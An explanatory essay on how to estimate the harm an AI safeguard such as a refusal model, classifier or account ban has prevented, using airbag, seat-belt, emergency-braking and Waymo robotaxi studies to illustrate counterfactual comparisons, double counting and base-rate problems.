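# Estimating the harm an AI safeguard prevented when it rarely fires

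## What it means for a safeguard to have prevented harm

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or helping a person cause it. Developers usually run several at once. They train the model itself to refuse certain requests. Classifiers are separate models that score the text going into or out of the main model and block text that scores above a threshold. Monitors follow AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) and halt the run, or alert a person, when the agent's actions look dangerous. Account actions are warnings, restrictions and bans that a developer imposes on users.

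Like airbags, these measures do nothing nearly all of the time. According to Mueller's *Airbags*, an overview for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, most front airbags inflate only in crashes at least about as severe as hitting a rigid wall at 16 mph, or at 10 to 12 mph if the occupant isn't wearing a seat belt. Figures from the robotaxi company Waymo, which compares its cars with human drivers, imply that human drivers in the same cities have a crash in which an airbag inflates about once every 620,000 miles, which is several decades of driving for most people. Classifiers act more often, but still rarely. Anthropic's have run with a refusal rate of about 0.05%, or one request in 2,000.

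Front airbags saved an estimated 70,059 lives in the United States through 2019. Analysts estimated how many people would have died without airbags and compared that with how many did die. Any claim that a safeguard prevented harm contains a counterfactual like this, meaning a claim about what would have happened had one thing been different. For a classifier, there is normally only a count of blocked requests, which doesn't include an estimate of what would have happened without the classifier.

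### Exposure, effectiveness and benefit

Prevented harm is the harm to expect without the safeguard minus the harm to expect with it, over the same amount of activity:

*prevented harm = exposure × (harm rate without the safeguard − harm rate with it)*

Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could arise, such as miles driven or conversations held. We can measure the rate of harm with the safeguard, at least in principle, because the safeguard is actually in place. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the rate without it, which is counterfactual.

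People often confuse two numbers that come out of this formula. Effectiveness is the difference between the two rates divided by the rate without the safeguard, expressed as a percentage. Benefit is the number of harms prevented. Mueller reports that front airbags lower driver deaths in frontal crashes by 29%, which is their effectiveness, while the 70,059 lives they saved are their benefit. Side airbags that protect the head are more effective, cutting a car driver's risk of death in a driver-side crash by 37%, but side airbags had saved only 2,252 lives by 2012. Part of the gap arises because the side airbag count ends earlier, but exposure matters too. Front airbags have been compulsory since the 1999 model year, while side airbags became nearly universal only around 2014. Similarly, a classifier that would stop 95% of attempts at some misuse is highly effective, but it has no benefit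 if nobody attempts that misuse.

Anyone who knows the effectiveness *E* can work from the harms that still occur to the harms prevented:

*prevented harm = harms still occurring × E / (1 − E)*

If airbags prevent 29% of the driver deaths that would otherwise occur in frontal crashes, they save 29 drivers for every 71 who still die, a multiplier of about 0.4 deaths prevented per death that occurs. At 90% effectiveness the multiplier is 9, at 98% it is 49, and at 99% it is 99. So the better the safeguard, the more the estimate of its benefit depends on the last percentage point of effectiveness, and the fewer harms remain from which to estimate that point (rare harms also need very large samples). Road-safety researchers have been able to measure the effect of airbags partly because airbags are much less effective than this, so many people still die despite having one.

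"Without the safeguard" needs spelling out as well. Mueller gives official estimates that a lap and shoulder belt alone cuts the risk of death in a frontal crash by 50%, an airbag alone by 34%, and the two together by 61%. Take 100 people who would die with neither. An airbag saves 34 of them if they have no belts, but if they are already wearing belts it saves only 11 more. The device and the crashes are the same, and the benefit is a third as large. AI safeguards stack in a similar way. A classifier placed behind a model that already refuses most dangerous requests can take credit only for what gets past the refusals, and a developer who adds up separate estimates for refusals, classifiers and bans will count many harms twice. (With belts and airbags, the sum would be 84 lives where the true figure is 61.)

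The measure can still be partly present in the comparison world. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* estimates that 48,352 lives were saved from 1999 to 2024, compared with a world in which the share of rated vehicles with a good rating had stayed where it was in the year each crash test began. The analysts took some care not to credit the tests with other improvements, for instance by limiting the comparison to vehicles with front airbags. But they also assumed that carmakers would otherwise have made no progress on these tests for up to 25 years, which seems to give the tests too much credit.

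### Why a count of firings is a different number

A firing is one occasion on which a safeguard acts: one airbag inflating, one answer blocked, one account closed. Firings are easy to count, but not every firing prevents harm. Blocking an answer may stop a user who would have done real damage, or only delay the damage by a week. The user may get what they wanted from another model, which only moves the harm (displacement). They may never have been capable of carrying out the plan, like someone who asks how to make a toxin but has neither a laboratory nor the skill to work in one. Or they may be a student with homework about toxins, in which case the firing was a false alarm. Airbags can also fire when they aren't needed. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, notes that airbags may inflate even in a minor crash, and that a seat belt alone may protect well enough in some moderate crashes.

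The count of firings can also be too low. People who know about a safeguard may be deterred from trying to cause harm, so it would never fire on them. The safeguard will also miss some of those who do try.

Suppose that users hold 1,000,000 conversations with a model and seek something harmful in 100 of them. If a classifier catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags about 1,090 conversations, but in only 90 of them is the user seeking something harmful.

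| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the 1,090 firings are true positives, even though the classifier gets 99.9% of the harmless conversations right. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones ten thousand to one, so a 0.1% error rate on them produces far more false firings than true ones.

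Even the 90 true firings prevent fewer than 90 harms. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 30 of the 100 harmful conversations would have led to actual harm without the classifier. The classifier stops 27 of those 30, but 9 of the 27 people it stops cause the same harm another way. Harm therefore falls from 30 cases to 12, so the classifier prevents 18 harms and is 60% effective. It prevents about one harm for every 60 firings.

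When one factor changes at a time, the number of firings hardly tracks the number of harms prevented. If engineers halve the rate of false alarms, firings drop from 1,090 to about 590, but the number of harms prevented stays at 18. If harmful attempts double, firings rise by only 8%, while the number of harms prevented doubles. If half of the would-be misusers hear about the classifier and give up permanently, firings fall to about 1,045, while the number of harms prevented rises from 18 to 24.

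The deterrence case also shows why the choice of exposure matters. A developer who measures exposure in harmful conversations instead of all conversations will count 50 of them, see the harm rate fall from 30% to 12%, and conclude that the classifier prevented 9 harms. This calculation leaves out the people the classifier deterred from trying, so its benefit will seem to have halved when it has grown by a third.

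Public accounts of AI misuse mostly describe cases where a safeguard fired. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks to scams. According to the headline of the Associated Press's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), this misuse "could have supported biological weapons". That is a counterfactual claim with no probability attached. Anthropic does try to go further by gauging uplift, the gain a person gets from AI over the other tools available. It looks at how much faster, wider and deeper an operation went with AI than it would have without. But this is an estimate of what the model contributed before anyone intervened. The harm a ban prevented depends on what the operators would have done next with the account and what they did next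 without it.

To separate the true firings from the rest afterwards, a developer usually needs the conversation itself, which may not be available. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. Retaining no data is good for customers' privacy but presumably leaves less to re-examine.

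### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Computer security is a well-documented case of people counting activity because they cannot measure the outcome. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its strongest models so that they can find flaws in widely used software. Although the project defends software and is not a safeguard on a model, it has the same measurement problem.

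By early November the project had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had been sent to the software's maintainers. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists 629 patched flaws. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the numbers differ because Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while Garrity counts only ledger entries with the status "fixed".

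Both numbers are small beside 37,966, and neither is a number of attacks prevented. Anthropic is fairly candid about this. It calls the number of confirmed flaws only "one proxy for impact", prefers the number of patches, and warns that users may not have installed the patches widely. Beyond installation lies the question of whether anyone would have attacked through the flaw at all. Garrity's own post, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), traces 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and finds that attackers have exploited two. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was oversold. It may be, but the figure is weak evidence, since a flaw that maintainers patched in time and a flaw that no attacker would ever have wanted both turn up as unexploited. (As KIberblick points out, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.)

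The harm Glasswing prevented also depends on whether somebody else would have found the flaws anyway. The number of duplicates doesn't measure this, because the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck nonetheless reads the rise in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 between September and November as confirming its warning that outsiders would find the flaws first, which would make Glasswing's contribution to fixing them close to nil. Flaws that were already known are listed as "withdrawn", along with retractions and some clerical changes, and there were 419 withdrawn entries in all. Anthropic's total of flaws reported to maintainers fell when it stopped counting duplicates, but no software became less secure as a result.

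A tally of findings also leaves out the work of checking reports, including those that turn out to be wrong or minor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing, according to Poireault. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 had low severity.

### The average effect and the single case

A developer that knew the harm rates both with and without its safeguard would know how much harm the safeguard prevented across all conversations. But it generally could not, even with more data, say whether a particular blocked conversation would have led to harm.

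Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate the point with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. The first kills no one who would have lived without it, but the second kills 10 such patients in every 100. The second offsets those deaths by saving 40 patients who would have died, compared with 30 for the first. Doctors prefer the first treatment, although survival rates alone don't justify that preference.

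To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues define harm against a default action, which might be no treatment or, in the case of AI, no safeguard. Given what did happen to a person, one asks how much better off they would have been under the default, counts zero wherever they would have been no better off, and averages over the possibilities:

*harm = expected value of max(0, well-being under the default − actual well-being)*

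Benefit is the reverse of harm: a treatment benefits a patient who lives but would have died without it. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in average outcome, which here is 30 lives per 100 patients for both treatments (30 minus 0, and 40 minus 10). A trial reveals that difference but not the benefit and harm separately, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. If 50% die untreated and 20% die treated, the share of patients who were killed by the treatment and would otherwise have lived could be anything from 0 to 20%. According to Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, a trial can determine that share only if the risk of death in one of its two groups is exactly 0 or 1.

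The same limits apply to the invented classifier, where harm fell from 30 cases per million conversations to 12. The classifier may have prevented 18 cases per million and caused none, or it may have prevented all 30 and caused 12 new ones, for example by blocking engineers who were trying to make an urgent repair. The range is narrow in absolute terms because the harms are rare, but this doesn't help identify which of the 1,090 firings changed the outcome.

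Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study software that restricts an expert to a shortlist of answers. The software does harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. Researchers can calculate how often this happens if they assume that shortening a list never turns an expert's right answer into a wrong one, as long as the right answer stays on it. No experiment can test this assumption, because it compares an expert's actual answer with the one the same expert would have given with a different list. Researchers can test a weaker assumption about average success rates, but it gives only an upper and a lower limit on the harm.

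The matching assumption for a safeguard is that it never hurts anyone who would have been fine without it. This was false for early airbags. Mueller cites an official estimate that inflating front airbags caused more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Most of the dead were passengers, and more than 90% of those passengers were children and infants. An overall comparison of death rates shows only the lives saved minus these deaths. Separating the two requires knowing how an airbag can kill someone who sits too close.

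Researchers disagree about whether anyone needs the individual counterfactual. The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that good treatment decisions depend on it. Their example is an invented drug that lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points overall, even though 21 men in every 100 would die with it and live without it. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the counterfactual reasoning is "entirely unnecessary" here. The drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would have chosen it themselves and raises it by 70 points among those who would not, so the harm is an ordinary difference in rates within a group that doctors can identify. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that whenever data of this kind imply that a treatment harmed some individuals, they imply a higher death rate under treatment in some such group.

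This reply seems right for a developer deciding whether to keep a classifier, or for which users to loosen it. That decision depends on how rates differ with and without the classifier, and for which users, so the developer doesn't have to settle what any one blocked user would have done. The reply is less useful to an investigator who wants to know whether closing a particular account stopped a particular attack, because rates can't establish that and the investigator has to rely on knowledge of the mechanism. It also requires rates for people with the safeguard and people without it, and a developer that runs its safeguards on all of its traffic has no rates for the second group.

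## The case for comparing harm rates with and without the safeguard

Road-safety researchers estimate the harm rate without a safeguard directly from people who don't have it. They count crashes or deaths among people with a device and among similar people without it, and compare the two. NHTSA uses this method, as do research groups funded by carmakers and insurers. They hold that only outcomes in the field show what a safeguard does. A device that performs well on a test track may do little on the road, because drivers switch it off or take more risks with it, or because real crashes differ from the ones the engineers planned for.

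Antilock brakes, for example, keep the wheels turning in a hard stop so that the driver can still steer. *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) reports that NHTSA found they prevented crashes and injuries but were not effective at preventing deaths. A developer who knew how the brakes worked and had seen only the crash figures would probably have expected them to prevent deaths too.

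Field outcomes take time to accumulate. NHTSA has evaluated vehicle safety technologies since 1975, but its 2004 estimate of lives saved left out electronic stability control and curtain airbags. Although both were already on sale, the cars that had them had not yet spent enough time on the road for a statistical analysis (Kahane, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, 2015).

### Comparing like with like

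People whose cars have a safety device usually differ from people whose cars don't, so a plain comparison of death rates can mislead. NHTSA usually starts by comparing cars built just before a model received a device with cars built just after. The two groups share most of their design and attract similar buyers, so a difference in death rates probably comes from the device, though carmakers sometimes change several things at once. Where it can, the agency repeats the analysis on later cars, and Kahane reports that the effectiveness of belts, frontal airbags and stability control has stayed quite stable.

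This design doesn't work well for seat belts, because the driver chooses whether to wear one. Cautious drivers buckle up more and probably have gentler crashes too, so belts would look better than they are. In 1986 Leonard Evans, then a researcher at General Motors, published a method called double-pair comparison to get around this problem. It uses one set of crashes in which the driver wore a belt and the front passenger did not, and another in which neither wore one.

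*R = (belted drivers' deaths ÷ their passengers' deaths) / (unbelted drivers' deaths ÷ their passengers' deaths)*

*effectiveness = 1 − R*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 drivers and 100 passengers die in the first set, a ratio of 0.60, and 210 drivers and 200 passengers die in the second, a ratio of 1.05. Then *R* is 0.60 / 1.05, or 0.57, and belts are 43% effective.

The passengers' deaths measure how severe the crashes were. None of the passengers wore a belt, so if belted drivers have less severe crashes, fewer of their passengers die, and the division cancels the difference. The method also doesn't need mileage data or records of crashes that everyone survived, since those crashes add nothing to any of the four counts.

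The comparison assumes that the driver's belt makes no difference to the passenger. An unbelted driver who is thrown sideways may kill the passenger, which would make belts look less effective than they are. Drivers who survive and falsely tell the police they were wearing a belt bias the estimate in the other direction, because their dead passengers are counted in the first set instead of the second.

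### Removing the devices one at a time

Each of these evaluations gives the effectiveness of one device. Kahane starts with the deaths that did happen and applies these results in sequence to estimate how many people would have died in cars with none of the devices.

Kahane's example begins with 381 recorded deaths of belted drivers in frontal crashes with other vehicles. The cars are from the 1999 model year and have airbags, three-point belts and energy-absorbing steering columns, a 1960s design that gives way when the driver's chest hits it. Kahane takes away the newest device first:

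- Airbags cut belted drivers' deaths in these crashes by 25.3%, so without them there would have been 381 / (1 − 0.253) = 510 deaths.
- Belts cut deaths by 42%, so without belts as well there would have been 510 / (1 − 0.42) = 879.
- The steering columns cut deaths by 12.1%, so with rigid columns there would have been 879 / (1 − 0.121) = 1,000.

Airbags therefore saved 129 drivers, belts 369 and steering columns 121, for a total of 619. Each step applies the same formula, which calculates harms prevented from harms that still occur, to the result of the previous step.

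The 619 lives saved are an estimate, and an error in any one percentage changes the total. If belts were 45% effective instead of 42%, the same 381 deaths would imply about 674 lives saved, or 55 more. Jensen, writing for the news organisation FairWarning, quotes NHTSA as conceding that no database holds enough information for "exact lives saved counts".

The method gives 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012 when applied to US records of fatal crashes and extended to the years before those records began in 1975. The yearly figure rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012, when seat belts accounted for 15,485. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a newer total of more than 860,000 deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019.

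Kahane's approach also avoids crediting the safety devices with the whole fall in deaths between 1960 and 2012, as a simple comparison of the two years might. Deaths of vehicle occupants per mile fell by 81% over that period, but on Kahane's figures they would have fallen by about 57% without any of these devices or seat belt use. Better roads, better emergency medicine and less drunk driving presumably caused much of that 57% fall, and Kahane deliberately leaves them out of the count.

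The trend in lives saved can also mislead. The yearly number fell from 30,312 in 2007 to 26,098 in 2011, even though the share of potential deaths that the devices prevented rose from 51% to 55%. There were fewer deaths to prevent because people were driving less, especially in the riskiest ways.

### Dividing the credit

Kahane points out that removing the devices in a different order might divide the 619 lives differently but would not change the total. If each device always prevents the same percentage of the deaths that remain, removing the belts first raises deaths from 381 to 657. Removing the airbags next raises them to 879, and removing the steering columns raises them to 1,000. In this order, belts get credit for 276 lives instead of 369, and airbags for 222 instead of 129. A device gets the least credit when it is removed first, because the other devices are still there to save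 many of the same people.

The same problem arises when several AI safeguards apply to one request. Suppose that 1,000 requests would each lead to harm if nothing stopped them. Of the requests that reach each safeguard, refusal training stops 80%, a classifier stops 90%, and account bans stop 50%. Ten get through, so the three safeguards together prevent 990 harms. The table gives each safeguard's credit at the two extremes, for the cars and for this invented case.

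| | Effectiveness | Credit if removed first | Credit if removed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags | 25.3% | 129 | 253 |
| Belts | 42% | 276 | 420 |
| Steering columns | 12.1% | 52 | 121 |
| **Sum (true total: 619)** | | **457** | **794** |
| Refusal training | 80% | 40 | 800 |
| Classifier | 90% | 90 | 900 |
| Account bans | 50% | 10 | 500 |
| **Sum (true total: 990)** | | **140** | **2,200** |

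The order matters far more for the AI safeguards because they are more effective. An airbag's credit roughly doubles between the two columns, while the credit for account bans rises from 10 to 500.

Some of these figures are right for particular decisions, though none is the true share of the bans. A developer considering whether to drop account bans and keep everything else should use 10, the number of extra harms that would follow. A developer with no safeguards who wants to know how much bans alone would achieve should use 500. Adding up the last column counts many harms twice.

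The calculation also assumes that a safeguard stops the same share of harm whatever else is in place, which is often untrue. If seat belts and airbags worked independently, the official estimates for each would imply that together they prevent 67% of deaths in frontal crashes, but the estimate for the two combined is 61%. AI safeguards may overlap more than that. A request disguised well enough to get past refusal training may also get past the classifier. If the developer bans accounts based on the classifier's flags, removing the classifier would also weaken the bans.

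Kahane's method removes the newest device first, which has the practical advantage of using each percentage under the conditions in which researchers measured it. The 42% for belts comes from cars that already had energy-absorbing columns, and the 25.3% for airbags comes from belted drivers in such cars. A different order would need other measurements, such as the effect of belts in cars that already have airbags. An AI developer copying this method would have to measure each new safeguard with the older ones running, and keep the results.

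Organisations also compete for credit. Carmakers install some safety devices before any rule requires them, so in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) separate the effects of voluntary installation from those of federal standards. They attribute 63% of the net benefits to the standards. When NHTSA announced the same research, it credited the standards with $17.3 trillion in benefits, including $6.4 trillion that Simons and colleagues class as voluntary.

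Insurers claim a share too. The 48,352 lives in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* come partly from improvements that NHTSA has already counted under its own headings, so nobody should add the two totals together. The insurers' figure also depends on who is in the comparison. It was 52,937 before the analysts separated belted from unbelted occupants, which they did because people in the worse-rated cars wore belts less often. (Part of the drop arises because the second calculation leaves out deaths where belt use was unknown.)

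### Counting an event that the safeguard can't affect

Many newer devices are designed to prevent the crash altogether. Automatic emergency braking detects a vehicle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. Double-pair comparison doesn't work here because the braking protects everyone in the car. Researchers need crash rates with and without the device, but police reports don't record how far each car had driven.

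Their usual solution is quasi-induced exposure, which replaces the missing mileage with a control event, one that the safeguard should not affect. For emergency braking, the control event is being struck from behind. This depends mostly on the other driver, but a car that spends more time in traffic will get hit more often. The number of times a group of cars has been struck from behind can therefore stand in for how much people drove them.

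*effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with the device) / (striking ÷ struck, without it)*

The largest studies of this kind come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and rival carmakers pool their data. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it as a neutral party. For PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025), nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, and MITRE matched those records to police reports from 16 states. Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it.

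That result depends on the control event being a good substitute for mileage. To check, the partnership collected odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles, some from dealer visits and some sent remotely by the cars. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) gives these counts:

| | Ran into vehicle ahead | Struck from behind | Miles driven (millions) |
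|---|---|---|---|
| With emergency braking | 6,104 | 25,925 | 66,761 |
| Without it | 5,213 | 10,502 | 23,680 |

Cars with emergency braking ran into another vehicle 0.235 times for each time they were struck, compared with 0.496 times for cars without it. The first ratio is 0.47 times the second, a reduction of about 53%.

This crude figure is a little too high, partly because cars with emergency braking tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less anyway. The analysts used a regression to adjust for model year, calendar year, state and whether the car belonged to a fleet, which lowered the estimated reduction to 48% (95% confidence interval 44% to 51%). They got nearly the same answer with a quite different measure of exposure. When they used miles driven instead of struck cars, the crude reduction was 58%, and the same adjustments lowered it to 50% (47% to 53%).

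Mileage data can also test the control event. Ideally, cars with and without emergency braking would be struck from behind equally often per mile. After adjustment, cars with it were struck 6% less often (1% to 10%). Analyzing each vehicle separately gave a wider interval, from 3% more often to 14% less often, so the difference may not be real.

If emergency braking does cause that 6% fall, quasi-induced exposure understates its effect. There are fewer struck cars than the miles driven would lead one to expect, so the analyst thinks people drove the equipped cars less than they did, and their rate of running into others seems too high. The correction is simple:

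*true effectiveness = 1 − (1 − measured effectiveness) × (1 − fall in the control event)*

With 48% measured and a 6% fall in the control event, the corrected figure is 1 − 0.52 × 0.94, or 51%, so the bias is about 3 percentage points. Even if the control event fell by 10%, the top of the narrower interval, the corrected figure would be only 53%.

The 6% could also reflect differences in who drives these cars and in what conditions, because the analysts had no data on drivers' age or sex, the weather, or the roads. People who own cars with emergency braking may drive in safer places or at quieter times, and so get hit less often for reasons unrelated to their brakes. If so, the control event properly corrects for those differences, the 48% needs no correction, and the mileage figure of 50% is slightly too high. The counts can't show which explanation is right, but the choice hardly matters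 for this device.

The choice between the control event and mileage can matter more for other systems. The partnership also uses being struck from behind as the control event for systems that keep a car in its lane, which target crashes where a single vehicle leaves the road. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) notes that such crashes are relatively common on fast rural roads, where rear-end crashes are less so. Being struck from behind is then a poorer guide to how much people drove where the harm arises. In the mileage study, active lane systems reduced these crashes by 15% using the control event (interval 3% to 26%) and by 13% using miles (−25% to 40%). Only the first interval excludes zero, so only the first result would lead a researcher to conclude that the systems work. The method may also be unreliable for fatal crashes.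 The analysts could not get stable results for deaths alone, and they cite earlier research suggesting that the basic assumptions may not hold there.

The records list the equipment a car left the factory with, but not whether it was switched on at the time of the crash. The estimates therefore measure the effect of installing a device, whether or not drivers keep it on. That is the right measure for a regulator deciding whether to require the device. But it is too low for an engineer who wants to know how well the device works when it's running, especially for lane-keeping systems, which drivers use less than the others.

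Another difficulty is that few recent cars lack emergency braking, so the analysts can no longer easily separate its effect from the general improvement in new cars. For model years from 2020 on, they subtract an allowance for that improvement. This is sensible, but part of the comparison for the newest cars then depends on an assumption about how much new cars have improved in general.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

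Waymo's robotaxis are the best-documented case of an AI system whose developer judges it by harm in real-world use. The comparison differs a little from the others because the AI is the driver, so the harm rate without it is the rate among people driving the same distance in the same areas.

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. The company puts the reduction at 95%, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is small enough for chance to matter, and by standard statistical limits it is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is very large even at the low end.

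The benchmark takes more care to calculate than the crash count. Waymo starts from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It then adjusts for location, because some parts of a city are much more dangerous than others. Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles in the suburbs and 5 in the centre, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 1.8 crashes per million miles. If robotaxis do 80% of their driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 4.2, because that's what human drivers would average with the same mix. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing the map into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drive there.

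Another adjustment accounts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas companies like Waymo have to report even minor contact. Waymo therefore raises the human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury to 3.77 per million miles. The rate for its own cars is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

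Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, because it has no estimate of how many go unreported. If some do, the true human rate is higher than 0.21 and the comparison understates the robotaxis' relative safety. The comparison could also overstate it, because Waymo counts one of its own crashes as serious only if the police report confirms it, and lists the severity as unknown when it can't get the report in time. When the total is about 3, one or two such cases would noticeably change the result.

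Waymo's location adjustment also doesn't account for time of day, because the human mileage data are yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the human benchmark is too low if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do.

Rear-end crashes offer a rough check on this comparison, using the logic of the control event. In a two-car rear-end crash, one car strikes the other, so human drivers are in each role about equally often. If Waymo's cars almost never ran into the vehicle ahead but were struck as often as anyone else's, they would have about half as many rear-end crashes as the benchmark. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with a reported injury, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from the benchmark. Injury crashes at intersections, where a careful driver can avoid more of them, were 96% below the benchmark. This is roughly the pattern we would expect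 if the benchmark were about right and the cars were much better at avoiding crashes. But the figures by crash type don't separate the cars that struck from those that were struck, so they don't prove it.

An outsider might still distrust the result, because Waymo calculates it and chose the comparison. Small choices can change the answer a lot. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An analyst who compared a company's rate of crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes would make the company look almost twice as bad as it should, and the opposite mistake would make it look better by the same factor.

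The choice of human driver is also open to dispute. Waymo's benchmark includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars, so beating it doesn't show that the robotaxi is better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo replies that it aims to measure the change from the status quo, and that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, which suggests that the age of the cars accounts for very little of the gap.

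Waymo responds to the criticism that it evaluates its own safety by saying that others can repeat the analysis. Its crash counts come from reports that federal rules require it to file, and NHTSA can investigate if the reports look wrong. Anyone can download the list of crashes, the miles by area and the benchmark data. Waymo also says it designed the research to comply with the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a published set of best practices for such studies. Among other things, the checklist covers how closely the human and automated data should match, and it recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. A car that goes 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000 and one that goes 500,000 against 250,000 both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has cut crashes by 25% and the second by 50%.

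This is a good reply to the suspicion that Waymo miscalculated, since others could easily find a mistake, but a weaker reply to doubts about the choice of benchmark. Scanlon, the first author of the checklist, also led the study that produced Waymo's human benchmarks, so the checklist is not fully independent of the work it is used to judge. The mileage figures also come from Waymo. Even so, the serious-injury advantage would disappear only if the human benchmark were about twenty times too high, and none of the known problems comes close to that.

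Waymo's cars have driven several hundred million miles, but the company says this is not yet enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. It therefore includes deaths in the serious-injury category and publishes no separate comparison. The lack of miles is one reason why it has also rerun past fatal crashes in simulation.

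## The case for reconstructing individual events

Comparing rates doesn't work when there are too few severe events. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that an automated driving system would need more than 10 billion miles on the road to show a statistically significant effect on fatal crashes. Waymo's 271 million miles are less than 3% of that.

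The alternative is to reconstruct severe past crashes on a computer and rerun each one with one element changed, such as the driver or the brakes. Researchers have used such counterfactual simulations since at least 2000 to predict the effects of driver aids before many cars had them. The argument for it is that a well-documented crash contains a lot of information about speeds, distances and sight lines, nearly all of which is lost in a crash rate. A rerun also addresses whether a safeguard changed the outcome of a particular event, which a crash rate does not.

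### How to rebuild a crash

Waymo's study of Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, shows the steps. The analysts began with all 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017, so they couldn't pick the cases that suited them. They obtained records for 92 and reconstructed all but one, where the road had changed too much. The first collisions in these crashes involved 166 road users. The analysts excluded 56 who weren't in a car or similar light vehicle, or who were towing something, and 19 on roads that Waymo's system couldn't use, such as those with speed limits above 45 mph. That left 91 drivers in 72 crashes, and the analysts replaced one driver in each of 91 simulations.

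An outside engineering firm worked out how each vehicle or person moved before the crash, using police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, the cars' data recorders. Waymo didn't tell the engineers who would use the reconstructions or why, so they had no reason to slant them.

Substituting the new driver can change whether the two cars meet at all. Suppose the original driver was doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone when another car ran a stop sign. Waymo's system keeps to the limit, so it takes 8 seconds to cover the last tenth of a mile instead of 5.5, and the other car has gone by the time it arrives. The simulation would record an avoided crash only because of the timing, and a car that arrives later could just as easily meet a different stop-sign runner. Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjust the starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither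 reacted.

The simulation then runs the same software as the robotaxis. Its sensors have noise, delays and limited range, so the software doesn't react to things a real car would have missed. The other road user follows the reconstructed path and does nothing to avoid the crash.

The last step converts each simulated collision into a risk of serious injury. For two vehicles, the analysts calculate how much the impact changes each vehicle's velocity and from which direction the force comes, then read the risk off curves fitted to records of real crashes. For pedestrians they use the speed of impact. Adding up the risks gives an overall figure:

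*reduction in injury risk = 1 − (total risk in the simulated crashes ÷ total risk in the original crashes)*

Suppose three original crashes carried risks of 80%, 50% and 20%. If the new driver avoids the first two and lowers the risk of the third to 15%, that driver has avoided 67% of the crashes but removed 90% of the total risk.

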